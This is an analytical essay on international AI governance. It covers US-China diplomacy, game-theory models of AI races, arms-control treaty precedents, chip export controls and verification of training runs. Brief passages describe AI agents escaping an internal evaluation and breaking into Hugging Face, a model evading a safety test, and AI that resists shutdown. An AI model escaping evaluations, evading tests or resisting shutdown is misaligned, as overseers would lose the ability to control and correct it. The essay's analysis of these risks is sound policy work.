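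France wants rules for the leading AI powers and also wants to become one, and these aims are in some tension. Barrot wanted states to regulate AI as they had regulated the atom. A day earlier, President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power, language models and AI industry, and acknowledged that a global race was already under way. He also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", Global Times reports. Rules could help France catch up, as a sceptic in Washington might argue, and that may well be part of their appeal. But being able to audit models would be useful to France whether or not it caught up.

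Barrot and Kratsios draw opposite lessons from nuclear history. Barrot was referring to the rules, and Kratsios to the reactors that people were too afraid to build. France's record counts somewhat against Kratsios, since France accepted international nuclear rules and still gets most of its electricity from reactors. But AI is harder to regulate in one respect, because inspectors can count fuel rods and weigh uranium, whereas the same AI model may help one user design a vaccine and another a pathogen.

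### India and the states outside the race

India has kept its distance from both camps. Its statement to the Council in September 2025, George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, recalled Prime Minister Narendra Modi's call for governance and standards that uphold shared values, address risks and build trust. They should also take account of countries' dependence on one another, promote innovation and make the benefits available to all. Almost any government could sign that. India's choices have been more revealing than its language. It hosted the AI Impact Summit at which Kratsios attacked global governance, and it stayed out of WAICO, the only one of the five founding members of BRICS to do so, as Vajiram and Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* points out. (BRICS is a group of large emerging economies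 that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed.)

India may have several motives for staying out of WAICO. It has a long-running border dispute with China, and Pakistan was a founding member. Joining a Chinese organisation could also put India's access to American chips at risk. Kratsios reminded his Delhi audience that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule which placed India in what he called a "supposed second tier" of customers for American AI. But if India wants to be heard, it also has reason not to endorse the American view that there should be no global rules at all. Kumar's advice to press both powers suits that position well.

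Other governments have complained more bluntly about concentrated power. At the 2025 debate Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said that Africa had suffered "in the wake of every critical invention", and gave the slave trade and gunpowder as examples. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that it refused to become "a lab rat" for new technologies. Panama asked for an international regulatory framework that would guarantee transparency and equal access. The United Nations summary records all three statements.

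Data centres, training and free models can partly solve Attaf's problem, and the United States and China are both offering them. Kabba's problem would remain even if every African ministry had an excellent model, because the companies and countries that made it would still decide what it could do and what came next. Algeria has joined WAICO, but Sierra Leone and Panama have not.

At the 2026 General Assembly, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks, which is closer to what Kabba requested. Global Times reports that he also urged the countries at the forefront of AI to strengthen dialogue and transparency. He has no power to make those countries submit to the framework.

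### Where the disagreements lie

The United States and China disagree most sharply over who should make the rules. The American government wants national governments, companies and the market to make them, while the Chinese government wants the UN to do so. Most states are closer to China's position on this question. According to CSIS, the United States was the only country to object when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025.

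The majority is less united than that suggests. Many developing countries want governments to control the process, including the appointment of scientific advisers, whereas many Western states want independent experts chosen on merit. Russia's demand that each state set its own controls on AI is close in practice to Kratsios's view that governance must be local, and to the respect for sovereignty in China's 2023 initiative. All three governments want to decide for themselves what happens inside their borders. Britain's single set of standards would take away some of that control, so on this point the United States and China are closer to each other than to Britain.

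The United States and China compete to supply AI, and neither has offered to build less of it, while Britain and Sierra Leone, for different reasons, want limits on developers. But many of the governments that complain about concentrated power also want more AI, sooner and more cheaply, and a supplier can meet that demand without accepting any limits. This weakens the pressure on both powers, and a state that depends on one of them for its data centres is unlikely to lead a campaign for limits on that country's AI labs.

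The US and Chinese governments differ less over open and closed models than their companies do. In Delhi, Kratsios also promoted open-source models, American ones that partners could train on their own data. The deeper disagreement is between people who fear dependence and those who fear misuse. People who want every country to own its AI will favour published parameters, as will Macron's auditors, who could examine such a model directly. But anyone worried about biological weapons will want the most capable models kept where a developer can still withdraw them. Delangue and Amodei, who both run American companies, took opposite sides on that question at the Council.

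The competing offers largely leave out military AI. WAICO's priorities are civilian, the four layers of the White House Accord cover only what companies do with their models, and states deliberately excluded military uses from the Global Dialogue. Yet these uses matter most to governments at war or near one. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine told the General Assembly in 2026 that there was "already a real possibility" of AI, and not only people, deciding what happens on the battlefield, according to ABC News. A year earlier, Pakistan's defence minister had told the Council that autonomous munitions had featured in his country's recent conflict with India, and Poland's president had said that the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. Guterres wanted a legally binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. In September Fu asked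 for humans to keep the final decision, so Beijing accepts the principle in words, but he proposed no way to check whether any army, including China's, was following it.

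## Whether AI rules can work without the leading rivals

Laid out in steps, the argument that AI norms need China, the United States and any other principal rival runs like this:

1. The gravest risks from AI cross borders.
2. Any leading developer could cause them, whatever country it works in.
3. A rule binds only those who accept it.
4. So a norm that the principal rivals stay out of will fail.

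Few people dispute that the most serious AI risks cross borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives this as one reason researchers recommend international agreements over domestic regulation. Another is that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so several governments will probably have to cooperate to check compliance.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is faster and easier without regard for its safety, so developers who ignore safety may get there first. The least cautious developer may then determine the outcome for everybody, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". This applies only to developers near the frontier. If one company were years ahead of the rest, its caution would matter far more than theirs, at least until they caught up.

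The law is fairly clear that a treaty binds only the states that join it. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which makes every treaty in force "binding upon the parties to it". The main exception is the Security Council's decisions, but China and the United States can veto those.

The conclusion still does not quite follow, because a state may behave as a rule requires without having accepted it, and a rule that covers only some developers may prevent some of the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) claims more carefully that shared standards and incident reports work to the extent that they cover the actors relevant to a given hazard, and that countries do not all need identical regulation. The argument for the conclusion also leaves out what happens after the rivals join, which two small games can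 help explain.

### Whether joining is enough

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B, with higher numbers being better.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

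If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get 2, although both would have had 3 if they had both been careful.

Negotiation alone does not change these numbers. Even if A promised to be careful and fully trusted B's promise, it would still gain a point by breaking its own. Careful development becomes the better choice only if the penalty for going fast exceeds 1 point. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, going fast against a careful rival yields 2.5 points instead of 4, less than the 3 from being careful. Against a fast rival, it yields 0.5 instead of 2, less than the 1 from being careful. If each side catches cheating only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 2 points to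 have the same effect, so enforcement depends on verification.

Now change how A and B feel about winning the race alone:

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A would rather be careful if B is careful (4 against 3) and would rather go fast if B goes fast (2 against 1). Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful then gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and going fast gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so being careful is better when *p* is greater than one half. Both will therefore be careful without any threat of punishment if each thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

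If the AI race is an assurance game, a credible promise from each side could be enough, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, promises do little without a penalty for breaking them. Neither Fu nor Kratsios made a promise in September that would have helped in either case.

The tables differ only in whether a country would rather win the race alone or have nobody race. The first fits a government that thinks the winner gains a lasting military and economic lead, and the second fits one that thinks the winner may lose control of what it has built. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios about AI safety, uses both, treating races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. In its scenario on autonomous weapons, a country does best by quietly accelerating while its rival accepts limits, and worst when the roles are reversed. The researchers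 chose these payoffs rather than measuring what any government wants.

Rivals could have even less reason to agree on safety rules than players in a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a single round gives each player 2 if both develop AI unsafely and 1 if both develop it safely. On those scores alone, they have nothing to negotiate about. But unsafe players build up a risk of disaster over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59 each, whatever that risk is, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The totals are equal when the risk is 9 in 68, or about 13 per cent. Above that level, both would gain from a deal, although unsafe development remains the tempting choice in every round.

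The 13 per cent comes from invented payoffs and doesn't measure how dangerous real AI is. But the structure of the game seems right, and in it a government's choice depends heavily on how serious it thinks the danger is. An official who dismisses such risks, as Kratsios does, has no reason to slow down for safety, even if China does, and a seat at the talks won't change that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials who take the risk seriously might still accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more hopefully that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

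Research on climate change gives some reason to doubt that. If everyone knew the exact temperature at which catastrophe would begin, the large emitters would have a selfish reason to stay below it, provided enough of the others did. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes work by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, who showed that uncertainty about the threshold turns this game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The problem is worse for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. It would be prudent to plan for the first table, in which joining the talks is not enough.

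### When one careless developer is enough

Whether a rule can work without a particular country also depends on how countries' efforts combine. Global public goods are benefits that reach every country and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted them by who has to supply them. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives polio eradication as an example of a "weakest link" good, because the disease survives if even one country lets the virus circulate. Slowing climate change is an "aggregate effort" good, which depends on the sum of countries' contributions. Monaco emits so little that its refusal to take part would make almost no difference, and a large enough group of countries can make most of the necessary emissions cuts. Barrett also describes goods that a single country can supply for everyone, such as a system for deflecting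 an asteroid.

Loss of control over AI is mainly a weakest-link problem, though far fewer countries could be the weak link than with polio. A system that escapes its developer and can resist being shut down would threaten people everywhere, including in countries whose laboratories had been careful. Only a few states can build such a system, and the United States and China are the most important of them. An agreement between Britain, Brazil and Kenya to keep frontier AI under control would do little to reduce this risk.

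Technical research on keeping AI under control is different, because one laboratory could solve a problem for all of them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) points out that a leading state may gain so much from safety that it pays for it regardless of what others contribute. This gives the United States and China each a reason to act without waiting for the other. The paper also points out that some safety work advances AI's capabilities too, which makes a government reluctant to share it with a rival. Even if a method were public, every frontier developer would still have to use it.

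Protection against engineered pathogens also depends on the weakest link, because an attack needs only one model that will help design a virus and one group able to make it. The response once people are infected depends on the weakest link too. Caparrós and Finus (2020) argue in *The Corona-Pandemic* that this was true of every measure countries took to contain COVID-19. The number of developers who matter is probably larger than for loss of control, and it will grow. A model can be dangerous in this way without being the best in the world, so companies a year or two behind the frontier also count, and an open-weight model with the necessary skill would be permanently available to everyone. AI rules are not the only defence, however, because an attacker also needs genetic material and laboratory equipment, and the sellers can check their customers.

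A norm without China or the United States could still do a good deal to reduce everyday misuse of AI, such as fraud, fake images and harassment, because the harm comes from many separate incidents. If thirty countries make their banks and online platforms better at catching AI-written scams, their citizens lose less money, even if other countries do nothing. Cyberattacks are a mixed case, since each repaired system reduces the damage, but one very capable model in the wrong hands could still cause a great deal of it.

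In a weakest-link problem, no country gains by doing more than the least careful one does. Caparrós and Finus report that players in experiments do not reliably settle on a high minimum, even when they are identical and would all benefit from a high one. When countries differ, some may prefer a lower level of protection, which makes the problem one of cooperation as well as coordination. The AI race experiment found, in the words of its title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. If governments behave like the players in that game, the country most likely to cut corners is the one that believes it is losing, so it is the worst one to leave out of an agreement.

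### Treaties that the major powers stayed out of

The best evidence against the argument that rules need the leading rivals is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States, China and Russia never joined. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, started the negotiations in 1996, after talks that required consensus had produced only modest limits on landmines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how he invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

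The treaty achieved a lot without them. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 member states have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Thirty-two have cleared every known minefield on their territory.

Some countries outside the treaty changed their behaviour too. Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, argues that the ban created a social standard strong enough to affect even the United States, and for a long period American practice supported this. The United States stayed out because it thought it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula, but Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that it produced no new ones, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, gave none to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024, and paid more than any other country for mine clearance. China has not promised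 to give up production, but Landmine Monitor knows of no active production there. E-International Relations' *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a review of Bower's book, limits his claim by pointing out that some outsiders have tried to get around the ban by promoting narrower legal rules of their own.

The mine ban treaty has been in trouble since 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine, where Russia has used mines extensively since 2022, says it has suspended the treaty during the war, which the text does not allow. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries are still members and that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, most of them civilians. Casualties were highest in Myanmar and Syria, so the withdrawals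 did not cause the five-year high, but Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

These five states behaved much as the assurance game predicts. They were willing to give up mines as long as they did not expect to fight a country that used them, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed that expectation. This supports the first argument, because a rival that had never accepted the rule eventually caused its neighbours to abandon it. Still, this took about 25 years and a major war, and no country far from Russia has followed.

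American compliance was even easier to reverse, because a country that follows a treaty's rules without joining it can stop whenever its leaders change their minds. The United States had made no commitment, so it didn't have to give the six months' notice required of each of the five members before they could leave. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden administration's restrictions in a memo and let commanders decide where to use certain mines that the treaty bans.

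The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives, has a similar history. MAG, a charity that clears mines, describes it as inspired by the Mine Ban Treaty. Governments concluded it in 2008, again without the United States, China or Russia. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention. Fruet (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that the convention's members met in Laos in the autumn of 2026, so it still operates. But in an August instalment of the same series, Yusupov (2026) warned of new procurement and proliferation of the weapons.

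The nuclear ban treaty has done much less. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and more than seventy, none of them nuclear-armed, have since joined. The nine countries that have nuclear weapons stayed away from the negotiations, and Yusupov reports that nuclear-armed states are still resisting disarmament and spending more on their arsenals.

Many of the countries that joined the mine ban had mines, and each stockpile they destroyed reduced the harm, because a mine injures people only where it lies. The members of the nuclear ban had no warheads to give up. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would be much like the nuclear ban, because most of its members would have no frontier AI to restrain. The mine ban is a better precedent for autonomous weapons, which many countries can build, and for everyday misuse.

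### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what a treaty can do without some of the major powers. It took effect in 1970, but China and France did not join until 1992. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, including these two, keep their weapons but obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. Its other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

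The treaty took effect without them, and most states without nuclear weapons joined before they did. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries also decided against building nuclear weapons because an ally promised to protect them. It never restrained India, Pakistan or Israel, which refused to join and built their own weapons, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

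France did fairly little damage while it was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China may have helped to create a new nuclear state. France said in 1968 that it would act as though it had joined. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and American officials later concluded that China had helped Pakistan design a bomb.

This history suggests that a rule can work without every major power, but that it needs the principal rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the text together and belonged to the treaty from the start, when China's arsenal was tiny by comparison. If the United States and China agreed on rules for frontier AI, the rules could probably survive for years without France or Russia. The treaty gives no reason to think that a group could regulate the frontier without either of the two leaders.

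The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uncomfortable model for the rest of the world. It placed the strictest duties on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five that had them gave up rather little. Sierra Leone and Algeria fear the same kind of arrangement for AI.

### Binding outsiders through trade

A coalition might not need its rivals' consent if it can penalise them for staying out. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, worked partly this way. Anomaly, summarising Barrett, writes that once a quorum of countries had signed, members imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. As more countries joined, the penalty for staying out grew, and each member could be confident that others would not gain by refusing. The sanctions correspond to the penalty in the first table that makes going fast unattractive. The Kyoto Protocol on climate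 change, by contrast, applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and gave more than 150 others an incentive to do nothing.

Anomaly thinks this explanation is incomplete because companies could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals cheaply, whereas replacing fossil fuels was expensive. Sanctions work when compliance costs a country less than the sanctions do. Frontier AI has no cheap substitute, and a government that expects the technology to determine its future security would accept losing a good deal of trade to keep developing it. A gentler method is to reward members instead of punishing outsiders. *Earth stewardship* mentions the economist William Nordhaus's suggestion that countries in a climate agreement give one another trade benefits that non-members do not get. In AI, the benefit could be access to computing power.

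The European Union has gone furthest in using its market to regulate foreign AI. Its AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and to foreign systems whose output people use there. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and fines can reach 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties. The EU therefore obtained safety commitments from American companies whose own government rejects global rules. But Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

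Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, although the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay matters less for frontier models than the term implies. Still, it suggests that a coalition can become less committed to rules that its own companies must also follow.

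Control over access to a market also gives regulators leverage only over what companies want to sell there. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal evaluation, which a company can run without any European customers. The AI Act exempts military systems. If a Chinese developer has published a model's parameters, keeping the company out of Europe would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

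Hardware is a stronger lever because developers can't train models without it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States dominate the steps that follow. A coalition of all these countries could refuse chips to any developer that broke its rules. It would probably need the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips, so it could use supply chains to put pressure on China but would have much less leverage over the United States.

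American export controls already put such pressure on China, but they differ from the Montreal sanctions, which a country could escape by complying with the protocol. Washington imposed the controls to preserve its lead and has not made them conditional on safety, so China cannot regain access to the best American chips by adopting safety rules. The controls therefore give Beijing no reason to be careful, and they strongly encourage it to develop its own chips, which would make the controls less effective in the long run.

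Countries that want AI rules mostly cannot impose them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the observation that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. The paper argues that coordinating on AI is harder than past arms control, including nuclear arms control, though it presents this as a qualitative judgement, not a proof. Europe is a partial exception because it has a large market, an important place in the chip supply chain and some interest in rules.

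### The cost of leaving China out

Governments have tried making AI norms without China. The G7 countries promoted the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in 2020 and brought together mostly democratic states to turn shared principles into projects. Its members included India and Mexico but not China. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, concludes that excluding such an important country reduced the scope of the norms the partnership could develop. The partnership combined its work with the OECD's in 2024.

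Besides China's exclusion, IDSA notes that nobody was accountable for carrying out the partnership's projects. China's presence would not have fixed that. The United States was a founding member, but it did not stay committed to international rules. But IDSA also says UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics had limited legitimacy, partly because the United States had not signed them. Other governments seem to take a set of norms less seriously when either country is left out.

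A country excluded from one group may also start its own. Brookings says that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, and WAICO is the obvious beginning. China might have founded WAICO anyway, since it offers Beijing influence in poorer countries. But exclusion lets Chinese diplomats present it as an answer to the "small circles" that Fu criticised at the Council. Two sets of standards would also be harder to reconcile later than one set would have been to negotiate.

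For weakest-link risks, the larger problem with China's absence is the loss of contact. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 alongside the United States and Britain, which showed some willingness to discuss frontier risks with them. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If a Chinese laboratory finds that one of its models can evade a standard safety test, it has no channel through that network to warn the governments that rely on the same test.

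## What the United States and China could agree on and check

A Chinese laboratory with such a warning may soon have another way to send it. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel between them for AI incidents. The agreement is the most concrete result of more than two years of official talks on AI. By mid-November, however, neither government had said which incidents it would use the channel for.

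### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the two sides published no joint statement.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in a single sentence that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were meeting in Lima at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific economies. Neither government gave up anything it openly wanted, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. Checking would require inspectors to look inside each country's most secret command systems. The statement also does not rule out using AI to interpret the radar data that a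 president sees minutes before deciding.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a trade truce. China's account listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation but gave no details. They met again in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the Beijing and Washington meetings.

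Trade officials did much of the preparation. The weekend before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his Chinese counterparts discussed AI in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the talks candid and constructive. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the two sides discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed limiting alerts to incidents that threaten national security.

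At the White House, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump resisted new curbs. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a modest one. The two countries had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, would hold the next exchange by November, and would establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

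China's State Council published almost the same words the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and announced that both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text kept "AI", although Beijing's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. The difference in name is harmless, but the lack of a threshold for using the channel is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give.

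In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

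In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he again told the APEC leaders that he opposed global AI rules.

The military part of the Shenzhen talks may turn out to matter more. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a television interview the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If they did, the principle now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But an interview with a treasury secretary is a weak basis for a rule about war, and Bessent described the agreement more narrowly as he went on. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first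 to "any military decisions" and then to "no major military operation". A single drone strike might be covered by the first description but not the second.

### The distillation dispute

While they negotiated, the two countries were also arguing about theft through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which costs much less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

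On 8 September 2026 the American cyber defence agency accused leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale knowledge distillation campaigns". China called the accusation "groundless" and a case of double standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had made a somewhat different argument in private at talks in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique.

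The dispute over distillation affects how much the United States would risk by slowing down. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they depend heavily on American progress, and Washington would risk less by restraining its own companies than its officials usually assume. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor among several. If they are right, the United States would lose more of its lead by pausing.

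Distillation also makes it harder to share safety information. The agent logs that Delangue wants companies to share would help outside researchers find dangerous behaviour, but would also be excellent training data for a rival's models.

### Chip controls

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in data centres outside China, which let them use American chips without importing them. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bessent told CNBC that the best chip China could still buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own.

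Congress may go further. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that members were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. An earlier proposal, the Chip Security Act of 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to confirm their location.

Supporters of the controls can reasonably argue that the controls help an agreement. They give Washington something to trade, since China has shown that it wants them lifted. A larger American lead also gives American companies more time to test their models before a competitor catches up. And the licences create records of who owns and rents advanced chips, which inspectors would need under any agreement to limit training. The controls seem to have an effect. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access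 to overseas chips.

But offering to relax chip controls would help in a negotiation only if the administration were willing to do it, and it appears to be keeping safety and chips apart. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he described American technological leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If Congress writes the controls into law, the president will also have less freedom to relax them at a summit.

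The controls have a worse effect on verification, because they give Chinese companies a reason to hide their hardware. A laboratory that bought smuggled chips cannot declare them without admitting it. Chips that China makes for itself will not appear in the sales records of Nvidia or its Taiwanese manufacturer. Export enforcement can also easily discredit technical tools for verification. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that there were any backdoors. A location check built into a chip could help both governments verify a treaty, but Beijing now associates the idea with American surveillance.

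As Washington uses the controls now, they mostly make an agreement harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test the recent improvement in relations. The controls could support an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for safety measures it could check.

### How each side could check the other

Suppose the two governments went further than they have and agreed that no company would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications) without declaring the run and testing the result for dangerous abilities. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The run would need

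10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds.

To finish the run in 100 days, a company would need about 290,000 H200s. With their cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 400 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized gas power station produces. That would be very hard to hide. A run one hundredth of the size would need 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and would fit in a warehouse. Verification through hardware therefore works best for the largest runs.

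**Counting chips.** Manufacturers would give every advanced chip an identity number and report the buyer. Owners would report where each chip was, and inspectors would visit a random sample. If 5 per cent of the registered chips had gone missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, because 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. The count would show the largest training run that each country could attempt, but not what anyone was doing with the chips. Sampling the register also cannot find chips that were never registered, so inspectors would have to monitor chip factories as well. This is feasible because so few factories can make advanced chips. The main secret at risk is how much computing power each country's armed forces and intelligence agencies have.

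**Inspecting data centres.** Satellites can find a 400-megawatt site by its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, without anyone's permission. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites to check their 1972 agreement on nuclear missiles, and accepted regular inspections on each other's soil only in 1987. Inspectors inside a site could count its chips and see how they were wired together, which could help show whether it was used for training. Training spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a model answering customers' questions runs on far fewer at a time.

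But that difference is becoming less useful. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding its successes, which looks much like ordinary use from outside. Visits also risk espionage, since a visitor near the machines might steal a model's parameters or learn how to break in later.

Sensors could replace some of the visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. Each government would also have to check that the other was not using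 the sensors to spy on it.

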